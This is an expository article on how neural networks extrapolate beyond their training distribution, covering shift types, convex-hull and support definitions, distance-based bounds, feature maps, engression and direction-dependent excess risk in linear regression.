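# How neural networks extrapolate beyond their training distribution, and why some directions of shift are safer than others

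## What it means to leave the training distribution

Extrapolation, in machine learning, is prediction on inputs unlike those a model learned from. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets these weights so that the function's outputs match known answers on a collection of examples. Standard theory assumes that later inputs come from the same source as the examples, but often they don't. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, describes a medical model moved to another hospital and a vision system used with a new camera in a new climate. Climate researchers extrapolate deliberately when they fit models to today's weather and apply them to projections of a different future (Buriticá and Engelke, 2024, *Progression*).

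How badly a model errs on such inputs depends on how far they have moved, and also on which way.

### Training and test distributions

Let $P$ be the training distribution, the probability distribution from which the training pairs of input $x$ and answer $y$ come, and let $Q$ be the test distribution, the one the model meets in use. A model's risk under either one is its average error there. Zhao splits the risk in use into two parts,

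$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P\to Q}(f),$$

where $\Delta$ is the price of changing distributions. Classical learning theory deals with $R_P$. Any difference between $P$ and $Q$ is a distribution shift; data from $P$ are in-distribution (ID), and data from some other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD).

Researchers classify shifts by what stays fixed. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule linking inputs to answers, $P(y\mid x)$, stays the same. For example, a hospital may start serving older patients, but a given scan still indicates the same disease. Under label shift, the frequency of each answer changes, but each answer still produces the same kinds of input, as when flu becomes more common in winter but causes the same symptoms. Under concept shift, the rule itself changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer. Zhao warns that these names are "diagnostic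 language, not guarantees". A method built for covariate shift helps only if the rule is in fact stable.

The three names don't distinguish inputs that resemble what the model has seen before from inputs that don't. To make that distinction, we need the support of a distribution, which is roughly the region where its probability lies. Formally, a point belongs to the support if every open neighbourhood of it has positive probability.

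When $Q$ stays inside the support of $P$, covariate shift has a textbook remedy called importance weighting, which Shimodaira proposed in 2000. Suppose a wildlife classifier trained on 90% daytime and 10% night-time photographs goes to a site where the split is even. Counting each night photograph $0.5/0.1 = 5$ times and each daytime one $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$ times makes the training set imitate the new site. In general the weight is the density ratio $q(x)/p(x)$, and

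$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\text{error}(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{P}\!\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\text{error}(x)\right].$$

Even where reweighting applies, a few heavily weighted examples end up determining the fit. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes the usual compromise, which is to raise the ratio to a power below one. This pulls the weights towards one, which reduces variance but gives up some of the correction. Much of the theory also assumes that the ratio is bounded or known exactly, according to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026).

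Now suppose the new site uses thermal cameras, and the training set contained no thermal images. The denominator $p(x)$ is then zero, and there are no thermal examples to reweight. Buriticá and Engelke exclude importance weighting from their problem for this reason. *Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) separates in-support shifts from out-of-support ones, and identifies a special case of out-of-support shift, "out-of-combination", where the parts of an input are familiar but their pairing is new. The usual names for shifts match this division only loosely. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) classifies covariate shift, label shift and spurious correlations as typically in-support, and "domain generalization" benchmarks, which test on a wholly new source of data, as nearly always out-of-support. In its experiments, pre-training on a broad dataset could help with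 extrapolation but not with other kinds of failure.

The definition of concept shift fails outside the training support. Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the training rule $P(y\mid x)$ is arbitrary at inputs to which $P$ assigns no probability, so the average change in the rule there can take any value. They repair the definition by comparing each test input mainly with nearby training inputs. Work on extrapolation usually avoids the problem by assuming that one true function holds everywhere and that the training data show part of it.

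### Two definitions of extrapolation

That is the set-up of Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*. Let $g$ be the true function on a domain $\mathcal{X}$, let $\mathcal{D}$ be the support of the training distribution, and let $f$ be the trained model. For a test distribution $Q$ that lives entirely on $\mathcal{X}\setminus\mathcal{D}$, the part of the domain outside the support, the extrapolation error is

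$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x),\,g(x))\big],$$

with $\ell$ a loss function such as the squared difference. A model extrapolates well if this number is small. Since it is an average over $Q$, it can be tiny for one choice of $Q$ and enormous for another.

The other common definition uses the convex hull of the training points, which is the smallest convex set that contains them all. In the plane, it is the shape inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Prediction inside the hull is interpolation, and prediction outside it is extrapolation. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) states this definition. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) concludes from it that in more than about a hundred dimensions, almost every new point requires extrapolation.

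A point lies outside the hull if it goes further in some direction than every training point. A plane has few very different directions, but a hundred-dimensional space has a great many, and a typical point is extreme in at least one of them. High-dimensional volume is also concentrated near the surface. In a 100-dimensional ball, 99.4% of the volume lies in the outer 5% of the radius. Bárány and Füredi proved a threshold for points drawn uniformly from a ball. As the dimension $d$ grows, the chance that a new point falls in the hull of $N$ earlier ones tends to 1 if $N$ exceeds $2^{d/2}/d$, and to 0 if $N$ is smaller. For $d=100$ the threshold is about $1.1\times10^{13}$ points. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has roughly a million training images with 150,528 pixel values each.

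Whether new images are likely to fall in the convex hull of the training images depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace containing the data. That dimension can be high even if the images lie on a low-dimensional curved surface, because even a one-dimensional curve can wind through all $d$ dimensions. Using a network's internal representation instead of the raw images doesn't help much. Balestriero and colleagues took the 512-number representation that a trained image network computes and kept only a few of the numbers, chosen at random. When they kept 10, 90% of ImageNet test images lay in the hull of the training images, but when they kept 30, only 1% did.

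This result implies less than the paper's title suggests. The test images came from the same distribution as the training images, so the experiments don't show whether networks can handle images from a different source, such as a thermal camera. They do show, as the paper itself concludes, that an input outside the hull won't necessarily make a network fail, since nearly all the inputs that accurate networks handle are outside it.

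Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputed the claim that networks therefore extrapolate. He trained small networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, then used a second network to compress the 128 activations of the last hidden layer into fewer numbers. Eight numbers, sometimes four, were enough to preserve accuracy, and in that compressed space nearly all test points fell inside the hull. With sixteen numbers, about half did, so he could test whether hull membership or distance to the nearest training point better predicted correct classification. Distance was predictive, and hull membership added little that was reliable. The two papers disagree about which space to measure in, but both conclude, seemingly correctly, that hull membership is a poor predictor of error.

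The hull and the support also differ, as *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) notes. If the training data form a ring, the centre of the ring is inside the hull but outside the support. Conversely, a fresh draw from a 100-dimensional cube is almost surely outside the hull, even though it is inside the support. The hull makes sense in one dimension, where it is the range from the smallest to the largest observation. Buriticá and Engelke argue for defining extrapolation relative to the sample in such cases, because the largest flood on record grows with the length of the record. For networks with many inputs the support is more useful, so "extrapolation" below means leaving the support unless the hull is named.

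### Which way a shift points

*To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) recommends examining the directions of extrapolation whenever a point falls outside the hull. A shift direction is the vector along which test data differ from training data. In input space, it might be the difference between the average test input and the average training input, such as "every pixel a little brighter". Training data vary a lot along some directions and not at all along others. If the training data lie on a plane in three-dimensional space, a test point outside the hull can be further out on the plane or off it altogether. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) calls leaving the plane "hyperpolation" and predicts that models will do worse off the plane.

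The same shift can differ greatly in size between input space and feature space, the space of a network's internal activations. Moving an object five pixels to the left changes thousands of pixel values but barely changes the features of a network designed to ignore position.

Shifts can also occur in task space, where each point is a whole task. For example, each weight vector $w$ defines the task "predict $y = w\cdot x$". If a model trained on some of these vectors is tested on another, the shift direction is the difference between the vectors, even if the inputs $x$ come from the training distribution. Task shifts matter for in-context learning, the ability of a transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) to perform a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights.

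People often say that networks handle linear shifts better than others, but "linear shift" has three meanings in the literature. Even in a toy case, a shift can be linear in one sense but not in another. Suppose the true function is $g(x_1,x_2)=3x_1+x_2^2$ and the training inputs fill the unit square.

A linear shift can mean a straight-line move in input or activation space, from $x$ to $x+\alpha v$ for a fixed direction $v$. Adding the same amount to every pixel of an image is one example. This definition specifies only the path, not how the correct answer changes along it.

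It can also be a move along which the target is linear. Raising $x_1$ from 0.5 to 5 is such a move, because $g$ rises by 3 for every unit of $x_1$. Raising $x_2$ from 0.5 to 5 also follows a straight path, but the target curves along it. A model that extrapolated from the edge of the square using the slope there would predict 9 for the $x_2^2$ term, but the true value is 25.

Leaving the training distribution can also mean moving to a linear combination of things seen in training. For example, a model trained to return $x_1$ and to return $x_2$ may now have to return $2x_1-x_2$. The new task's weight vector, $(2,-1)$, is a combination of the old ones, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. This definition excludes something only when the things seen in training don't span the whole space. It excludes no inputs in the toy case, because every point of the plane is a combination of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Also,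 the value of $g$ at a sum of two inputs generally isn't the sum of its values at each.

Evidence for one of these is therefore not evidence for the others.

### Bounds that measure distance only

Traditional analyses of distribution shift ignore its direction. Since the 2000s, theorists have proved many results showing that OOD error is at most ID error plus a distance between the two distributions. Chen and Xia trace these distances from early measures designed for two-class problems to the Wasserstein distance, now a common choice. If each distribution is a pile of sand, the Wasserstein-1 distance $W_1(P,Q)$ is the smallest average distance the grains must travel to turn one pile into the other. Wasserstein-2 is the square root of the smallest average squared distance.

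Guerra, Nelsen and Yang (2025), in *Learning Where to Learn*, give a clean version. Call a function's steepest rate of change, over all places and directions, its Lipschitz constant $L$. Then for a target $g$ and a model $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\,|f-g| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{P}\,|f-g| \;+\; (L_f+L_g)\,W_1(P,Q).$$

Each function changes no faster than its Lipschitz constant, so the gap between them changes by at most $L_f+L_g$ per unit of distance. The optimal transport plan moves the training distribution onto the test distribution with the smallest average distance moved. Where probability mass moves a distance $t$, the gap grows by at most $(L_f+L_g)\,t$, and averaging over all the mass gives the last term of the bound. For squared error, a similar bound holds with $W_2$ and a more complicated constant.

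A worked example shows what this leaves out. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, consider training data spread uniformly over the unit cube $[0,1]^d$ and test data spread uniformly over a slightly larger one, $[0,1+\delta]^d$. The cheapest plan multiplies every coordinate by $1+\delta$. Each coordinate then moves by $\delta x_i$, and since $x_i^2$ averages $1/3$ on the unit interval,

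$$W_2^2 = \delta^2\sum_{i=1}^{d}\mathbb{E}[x_i^2] = \frac{\delta^2 d}{3}, \qquad W_2 = \delta\sqrt{d/3}.$$

With 100 dimensions and a 10% stretch, $W_2 = 0.1\times\sqrt{100/3}\approx 0.58$. Now leave the cube's size alone and slide it by 0.58 along its first coordinate. Every grain travels 0.58, so the distance is again 0.58. ($W_1$ comes out at about 0.58 in both cases too.)

In the stretched cube, a typical test point has about nine coordinates beyond the old limit of 1, none by more than 0.1. In the shifted cube, 99 coordinates keep their original distribution and one runs up to 1.58. If neither the target nor the model depends on that coordinate, the shift adds no error. If the target bends sharply along it just past 1, the shift may cause very large errors while the stretch adds little. The bound is the same in all these cases because shifting a distribution by a vector $v$ yields a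 distance equal to the length of $v$, whatever its direction, and the Lipschitz constant reflects only the steepest slope in any direction.

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, give a starker example. A linear classifier has a boundary through the origin, its training inputs lie on one sphere around the origin, and its test inputs lie on another. The supports do not overlap, density ratios diverge, and the Wasserstein distance is as large as the gap between the spheres. Yet the classifier's output depends only on the angle of the input, so rescaling the inputs does not change its error. They also object that such distances are symmetric, whereas transfer need not be. When the task is to find a cut-off on a line, moving from data that are sparse near the cut-off to data that are dense there is harder than the reverse, even though the distance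 between the two distributions is the same in both directions.

The bound still holds, and it is useful for small shifts. When its value is large, it can't guarantee a small error, but the error may still be small. Adcock and colleagues trained networks on an engineering formula for aircraft wing weight and on a fluid-flow problem, and found that the OOD error kept falling as training data grew, even where the Wasserstein distance was large. They explain this by the smoothness of the target function.

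### What training brings in

Guerra and colleagues also acknowledge that their bound is limited because it covers every pair of functions with the given slopes, including models that no training run would produce. Predicting what a network does in a particular direction requires knowing something about which functions training produces.

Many of the networks in this literature are ReLU networks. Each unit takes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and outputs $\max(0,z)$, which is zero when $z$ is negative and $z$ otherwise. Sums of such functions are piecewise linear, so the network divides its input space into finitely many regions and is linear on each. This strongly affects how it behaves far from the training data.

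Gradient descent sets a network's weights by calculating how a small change in each one would affect the training error, adjusting them all slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeating. Large networks have far more weights than the training examples can determine, so many different settings fit the data perfectly.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner end up with one of these fits rather than another. Given three points on a line, one learner returns the line and another returns a curve that wiggles through all three, and both fit the data equally well. The bias comes partly from the architecture and partly from gradient descent. Xu and colleagues observe that because networks can approximate almost any function, they could seemingly behave arbitrarily outside the training data, but that training by gradient descent constrains them.

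The neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018, makes part of this bias calculable. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$ it is

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x'),$$

where $\nabla_\theta f(x)$ lists how the output at $x$ responds to each weight. If $K(x,x')$ is large, a training step that corrects the output at $x'$ also moves the output at $x$. In a network that is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and trains in infinitesimal steps, $K$ stays fixed throughout. With squared error, training then amounts to kernel regression, in which the prediction at a new point is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training points (plus whatever the untrained network gave there). The behaviour outside the support follows from the formula for $K$. Real networks have finite width and their features change as they learn, and Zhao cautions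 that theory of this kind may explain why training converges without explaining how features form.

The vectors $\nabla_\theta f(x)$ also define a feature space in which to look for directions of shift. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) predicts that extrapolation fails when a test input points along directions of this space that the training data leave empty. The experiment behind this prediction trained a network on the handwritten digits 0 to 4. Those five classes formed separate clusters, while 5 to 9 stayed mixed together, including the 7s, even though they resemble 1s. This is unsurprising, since nothing in the training rewarded telling the unseen digits apart. A more informative result from the same work is that accuracy correlated positively with how closely the test data resembled the training data in this space.

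## Why training data alone cannot fix the continuation

A training set, however large, constrains a function only where its inputs lie. If a function fits the data, adding a second function that is zero throughout the training region leaves the fit unchanged. The second function can take any values outside that region, so the sum can too. Every extrapolation therefore rests on an assumption, whether from the network's inductive bias or from the person who chose the input encoding.

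### Functions that agree on the training region

The competing functions need not be contrived. The degree-9 Taylor polynomial of the sine,

$$x-\frac{x^3}{3!}+\frac{x^5}{5!}-\frac{x^7}{7!}+\frac{x^9}{9!},$$

stays within 0.007 of $\sin x$ everywhere between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. At $3\pi$ the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, call two functions observationally equivalent on a training window, up to a tolerance $\varepsilon$, if their root-mean-square difference over the training inputs is at most $\varepsilon$. For the sine and its polynomial, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.0016.

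Noise makes such pairs harder to tell apart. Suppose that $n$ training answers come from one of two observationally equivalent functions, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on each answer, and that some test has to pick the right function. Aguilar and colleagues prove that for at least one of the two functions, the test's chance of being right is at most

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right),$$

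where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The proof is geometric. Fix the inputs, and treat the $n$ answers as one point in $n$-dimensional space. Each function puts the centre of the noise at a different place, and the two centres are typically about $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$ apart. The best test picks the nearer centre, and it errs when the noise carries the point more than half of the way towards the wrong one. The probability that this doesn't happen is the expression above. (Averaging over random inputs can't push the result higher, because this probability is a concave function of the squared distance.)

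With $n=100$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\sigma=0.2$, the argument of $\Phi$ is $10\times0.01/0.4=0.25$, so the chance of success is at most about 0.60, compared with 0.50 for a coin toss. A 95% chance of success requires at least about 4,300 samples. If the two functions agree exactly on the window, $\varepsilon$ is zero and no number of samples helps. The result applies to every method that uses only data from the window, including cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data and scores a model on it.

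The bound becomes weak when noise is low or samples are plentiful. Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to their sine and power-law experiments, described below. With noise-free data, anyone choosing between only the sine and the polynomial could identify the right one at once. But a network can represent many other functions, and in practice many of them fit the data about equally well.

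The result also differs from the "no free lunch" theorems, under which all learners do equally well on unseen inputs when averaged over every possible labelling. Those theorems no longer apply if we assume that nearby inputs have similar answers, but that assumption doesn't determine the continuation here, because the sine and the polynomial are both smooth.

### Feature maps as assumptions

Aguilar and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers on 128 noise-free points of the sine function between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, then tested it between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. They measured the average error as a percentage of the target's average size, so always predicting zero would score 100%. The network's error was 0.3% inside the training window and 155.9% outside it. When they trained the same network with the pair $(\sin x,\cos x)$ as input instead of $x$, its error was 0.3% both inside and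 outside the window.

A feature map is a fixed transformation applied to the inputs before training, and this one wraps the number line around a circle. The points $x$ and $x+2\pi$ land on the same spot, so the test window covers the same part of the circle as the training window, and the network doesn't have to extrapolate in the new coordinates. This relies on the assumption that the target repeats every $2\pi$. If the polynomial had been the true target, the same network would have scored 99.8%.

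Models pre-trained on other data still need an assumption. TabPFN and TimesFM are transformers pre-trained to make predictions from tables and to forecast time series, respectively. Aguilar and colleagues left the weights of both unchanged and varied only the input format. TabPFN's error on the sine fell from 226.2% with $x$ to 0.1% with the circular features, while TimesFM's fell from 8.9% to 1.0%. TimesFM's low initial error seems to come from a bias toward periodic continuations. When the points came from the polynomial instead, its forecast still followed the sine, with an error of 9.5% against the sine and 99.8% against the polynomial.

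A second experiment gives stronger evidence that the assumption can matter more than the data. The functions $x^2$ and $4^{x-1}$ are equal at $x=1$ and $x=2$ and differ by about 0.25 halfway between. At $x=10$ they are 100 and 262,144. Aguilar and colleagues drew 150 noisy points between $x=1$ and $x=2$ from each function. They fitted straight lines by least squares in two sets of coordinates, one with both axes logarithmic, which makes a power law a straight line, and one with only the vertical axis logarithmic, which does the same for an exponential. They then measured the errors between $x=2$ and $x=10$.

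| Source of the data | Coordinates of the line | Error against $x^2$ | Error against $4^{x-1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2$ | $\log x$, $\log y$ | 3.2% | 99.8% |
| $4^{x-1}$ | $\log x$, $\log y$ | 5.6% | 99.8% |
| $x^2$ | $x$, $\log y$ | over 9,999% | 13.5% |
| $4^{x-1}$ | $x$, $\log y$ | over 9,999% | 12.8% |

Changing the function that generated the data hardly changes the extrapolation. A straight line fitted in log-log coordinates continues as a power law even when the points came from the exponential, and its predictions are within 5.6% of the wrong function.

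The right coordinates only help if the model can continue a straight line. On data from $x^2$ in doubly logarithmic coordinates, least squares had an error of 3.2%, a neural network 83.3% and TabPFN 85.4%. The logarithm maps the training window to $[0, 0.69]$ and the test window to $[0.69, 2.30]$. Unlike the circle, it leaves the test inputs outside the training range, so the model still has to extrapolate. Least squares extrapolates along a line by construction. Other architectures extrapolate in their own ways, and some have the required nonlinearity built in.

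The same thing happened with real planets. Kepler's third law makes a planet's orbital period proportional to $a^{1.5}M^{-0.5}$, where $a$ is the size of the orbit and $M$ is the mass of the star. Aguilar and colleagues fitted models to 1,881 planets that orbit their stars at less than half the Earth's distance from the Sun, and tested them on 481 that orbit further out. Least squares on the logarithms of $a$ and $M$ recovered exponents of 1.493 and −0.493, and had an error of 3.8% on the outer planets. A neural network trained on the same logarithms had an error of 60.9% on them, although it was almost as accurate as least squares inside the training range.

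For images, a feature map can be a colour correction. Hospitals stain tissue samples differently, and a network that Aguilar and colleagues trained to detect tumours on slides from three hospitals did much worse on slides from another. Its area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) fell from 0.998 to 0.754. A correction based on how dyes absorb light brought the new hospital's colours back among the training colours and raised the score to 0.984. Simply standardising the colour channels of each image worked equally well (0.987), so the correction didn't have to model the physics. It had to adjust each image in a way that removed the difference between hospitals.

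A network that can adjust its own features may still not learn the right ones from training data. On a target built from sines of two inputs, networks with adjustable frequencies had an average error of 0.509 outside the training window, compared with 0.560 for networks on the raw inputs and 0.003 for networks with the exact circular features. This was a hard test because the adjustable frequencies started from deliberately poor values, but correcting them would have done little to reduce the error inside the window. In a related test, features whose frequency was 10% too low gave a smaller error inside the window than the exact features (0.004 against 0.008) but an error about thirty times larger outside it.

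*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model generalises beyond its training distribution only if its representation has the same structure as the mechanism that generated the data, and that the known repairs work because a person supplied that structure. The second claim fits the experiments above well. The first seems too strong, at least for moderate distances, because a slightly wrong assumption can still be useful. When the feature map's frequency was 2% too low, the error outside the window was 0.05, compared with 0.55 without a feature map.

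Applying the right transformation to only some of the inputs can also increase error. When the target contained a product of the sines of four inputs, applying the circular map to one, two or three of them gave errors between 0.50 and 0.60, compared with 0.35 for leaving all four raw.

### Data from just past the edge

If two candidate functions separate beyond the edge, a few observations there can be worth more than many inside. Aguilar and colleagues show that the best test on $n_V$ points from a strip past the edge is right with probability

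$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n_V}\,\Delta_V}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Delta_V$ is the root-mean-square gap between the functions on those points. If the gap grows by $r$ per unit of distance, then $\Delta_V$ is about $r/\sqrt{3}$ times the strip's width. Return to the earlier example, in which $\sigma=0.2$ and 100 points inside the window allowed at most a 60% chance. If the functions separate with $r=1$, ten points spread over a strip 0.3 wide give about 91%.

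This also suggests choosing between feature maps by fitting each candidate on the training window and scoring it on the strip. Aguilar and colleagues tried this on a noisy sine with 200 training points between $-\pi$ and 0. They compared least-squares fits on circular features, polynomials of degree 7 and 9, and raw $x$. Cross-validation within the window selected the circular features in 81.3% of 300 trials and a polynomial in the rest. Scoring on points between 0 and $\pi$ selected the circular features in every trial.

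That strip was as wide as the training window, which requires a lot of new data. With 100 points in a strip 5% as wide as the window, the success rate was 90%. With a strip about 1% as wide, the rate was 72%, worse than cross-validation. A strip also doesn't end the ambiguity, because two functions that agree on the window and the strip can still diverge beyond the strip.

### Bounding the continuation by the slopes already seen

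A feature map commits the model to one continuation, but we can also assume less and accept a range of answers. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) measures this range for a given class of functions as the greatest possible gap, at distance $\delta$ outside the support, between two functions in the class that agree everywhere on the support. For linear functions the gap is zero. For functions with Lipschitz constant $L$ it is $2L\delta$, because one function can rise at rate $L$ while the other falls at the same rate. For increasing functions with no limit on their slope, it is infinite.

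Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, make an assumption that depends on the direction. A directional derivative is the slope of a function as the input moves along a given direction. They assume that in every direction, the slopes outside the support stay between the smallest and the largest slope that occur inside it. For a point $x$ outside the support and any starting point $x_0$ inside it, let $m_v$ and $M_v$ be the smallest and largest slopes inside the support along the direction $v$ from $x_0$ to $x$. Then

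$$f(x_0)+m_v\,\|x-x_0\|\;\le\; f(x)\;\le\; f(x_0)+M_v\,\|x-x_0\|.$$

This holds for every starting point, so the final interval uses the highest of the lower limits and the lowest of the upper ones.

In one dimension, the best point to extrapolate from is the edge of the support. Suppose the function equals 5 there and its slope inside the support ranges from 1 to 3. If the slope stays in that range beyond the edge, the value at distance 2 must lie between $5+1\times2=7$ and $5+3\times2=11$. Pfister and Bühlmann prove that the midpoint, 9, is the prediction with the smallest worst-case squared error. If the slope inside the support is 2 everywhere, both limits equal $5+2\times2=9$, so the value is known exactly. In either case, a Lipschitz constant of 3 alone would allow any value from −1 to 11.

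The width of the interval is the distance times the spread of the slopes, so it measures how risky a direction is. Along a direction in which the target is linear, the width is zero however far the input moves. For example, if the target depends only on the first input, changing the others by any amount leaves the width at zero. Pfister and Bühlmann divide the width by the standard deviation of the noise in the data to get an extrapolation score. A score above 1 means that the uncertainty from extrapolating is greater than the noise.

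The score is reliable only if the assumption holds. In the earlier toy function $g(x_1,x_2)=3x_1+x_2^2$, with training inputs in the unit square, the slope along $x_1$ is always 3, so the interval has no width and the prediction is right. Along $x_2$, the slopes inside the square run from 0 to 2, so at $x_2=5$ the interval for the $x_2^2$ term runs from $1+0\times4=1$ to $1+2\times4=9$. The true value is 25, because the slope rises to 10 by $x_2=5$, well outside the assumed range.

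Pfister and Bühlmann also allow the assumption to apply to higher derivatives. The second derivative of $x_2^2$ is 2 everywhere, so a second-order expansion from the edge gives the exact value, $1+2\times4+\tfrac12\times2\times4^2=25$. The continuation of a nonlinear target can therefore be certain, but someone has to decide which derivative to trust, and they can't determine that from the training data.

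The sine satisfies the assumption about first derivatives. Its slopes in the training window lie between −1 and 1, which rules out the Taylor polynomial soon after the edge. But at $3\pi$ the interval runs from −6.28 to 6.28, far wider than the sine's range. The method also requires estimates of derivatives, which are hard to get with many inputs. Pfister and Bühlmann note that the derivatives of trained neural networks are often badly behaved, and they estimate slopes with random forests instead. For a model that takes thousands of pixels as input, the interval's width is so far more useful as a concept than as a number to compute.

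Assumptions about structure can narrow the range in other ways, for instance that the target is a sum of functions of one input each.

### Noise that reaches past the edge

Engression, Shen and Meinshausen's method, uses the noise in the training data to learn about the function beyond the edge of the support. Regression models usually add noise to the output, $Y=g(X)+\eta$, so every recorded output depends on the value of $g$ at an input inside the support. Shen and Meinshausen instead add the noise to the input, before the nonlinearity, $Y=g(X+\eta)$. If the largest recorded input is 10 and the noise can be as large as 2, some of the outputs recorded at 10 are values of $g$ at inputs between 10 and 12.

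To use those answers, the method must estimate how large the noise was. Suppose $g$ is increasing and the noise has median zero and the same distribution at every input. The median answer at each input is then the value of $g$ there. If the 90th percentile of the answers at input 6 equals the median answer at input 7.5, the 90th percentile of the noise must be 1.5. The 90th percentile of the answers at input 10 is then $g(11.5)$, a value of the function beyond the edge. Ordinary regression discards this information because it fits only the average answer at each input.

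Engression instead trains a network to reproduce the whole distribution of answers. The network $f(x,\epsilon)$ receives the input and a random number, so that repeated runs give different outputs, and training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,|Y-f(X,\epsilon)|-\tfrac12\,|f(X,\epsilon)-f(X,\epsilon')|\,\Big],$$

where $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon'$ are independent random numbers. The first term pulls the outputs towards the data, and the second rewards them for spreading out. Together they reach their minimum when the outputs have the same distribution as the real answers.

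Shen and Meinshausen prove that with unlimited data, engression recovers $g$ up to a distance $\eta_{\max}$ past the edge of the training data, where $\eta_{\max}$ is the largest possible noise, so more noise allows extrapolation further out. The theorem requires a strictly monotone, nonlinear $g$ and symmetric noise that enters before the nonlinearity. *ANGLE* (Pathak, Roy and Chakraborty, 2026) adapts engression to outputs that are angles, such as wind directions, and also needs stronger assumptions for extrapolation than for ordinary prediction.

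In a test on air-quality measurements, Shen and Meinshausen trained networks to predict one pollutant from another, using only the lowest quarter of the predictor's values. They varied the number of layers from three to nine and trained each network from ten random starts. Networks trained by ordinary regression fitted the training data well, but their predictions diverged widely beyond the training range, especially in networks with more layers. The engression networks' predictions stayed close to one another and to the real measurements for some distance beyond that range, then began to diverge.

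We can partly check from the training data where the noise enters. If it enters before the nonlinearity, the answers should spread out more where $g$ is steep. If the spread is the same everywhere, the model can only explain it with a constant slope. Shen and Meinshausen analyse engression in a small case of this kind, where the target is quadratic, the noise is actually added to the output, and the training inputs take only two values. As the data grow, the fit converges to the straight line through the average answers at those two inputs. For a true curve $x+x^2$ and training inputs 1 and 2, that line is $4x-2$. At $x=5$ it gives 18, while the true value is 30. Least squares with a quadratic model has no unique answer there, since infinitely many parabolas pass through two points.

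## Safe and unsafe directions in linear and kernel regression

When the true function and the model are both linear, we know the function stays linear outside the training data, and only its slopes are unknown. The training data determine some slopes more precisely than others, so the error after a shift depends on the direction of the shift. In this case we can calculate that dependence exactly.

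### Excess risk in linear regression

Suppose that every answer is $y=w\cdot x+\varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and that $w$ is the same in training and in use. A model with fitted weights $\hat w$ then misses by $\varepsilon-(\hat w-w)\cdot x$. Squaring this and averaging over the test distribution $Q$ gives $\sigma^2$, which no model can avoid, plus

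$$(\hat w-w)^{\top}\,\Sigma_{\text{test}}\,(\hat w-w),\qquad \Sigma_{\text{test}}=\mathbb{E}_Q[xx^{\top}].$$

(The cross term averages to zero because the noise is independent of the input.) This quantity is the excess risk, the model's expected error beyond that of the best possible predictor. If the test inputs have mean zero, $\Sigma_{\text{test}}$ is their covariance matrix, with the variance of each input variable on its diagonal. The more the test inputs vary along a direction, the more a weight error in that direction increases the excess risk.

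Those errors come from noise in the training answers. Stack the $n$ training inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$. Least squares then gives $\hat w-w=(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ now lists the noise in all $n$ answers. The covariance matrix of this error is $\sigma^2(X^{\top}X)^{-1}$, which equals $(\sigma^2/n)\,\Sigma_{\text{train}}^{-1}$ if we write $\Sigma_{\text{train}}$ for $X^{\top}X/n$. Substituting it into the excess risk gives an expected value of

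$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\operatorname{tr}\!\big(\Sigma_{\text{train}}^{-1}\Sigma_{\text{test}}\big),$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The calculation assumes a fixed design, meaning that the training inputs stay the same and only the noise varies. If the inputs are random draws from a Gaussian distribution with covariance $\Sigma_{\text{train}}$, the formula has $n-d-1$ in place of $n$, with $d$ the number of inputs, as Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021) show in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*. With many more examples than inputs, this makes little difference.

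Take two inputs with $\Sigma_{\text{train}}=\operatorname{diag}(1,\,0.01)$, so the training data vary a hundred times more along the first axis than along the second. Let $n=100$ and $\sigma^2=1$. Without a shift the trace is 2 and the expected excess risk is 0.02. Adding one unit of test variance along the first axis gives

$$\tfrac{1}{100}\left(\tfrac{2}{1}+\tfrac{0.01}{0.01}\right)=0.03,$$

whereas adding it along the second gives

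$$\tfrac{1}{100}\left(\tfrac{1}{1}+\tfrac{1.01}{0.01}\right)=1.02.$$

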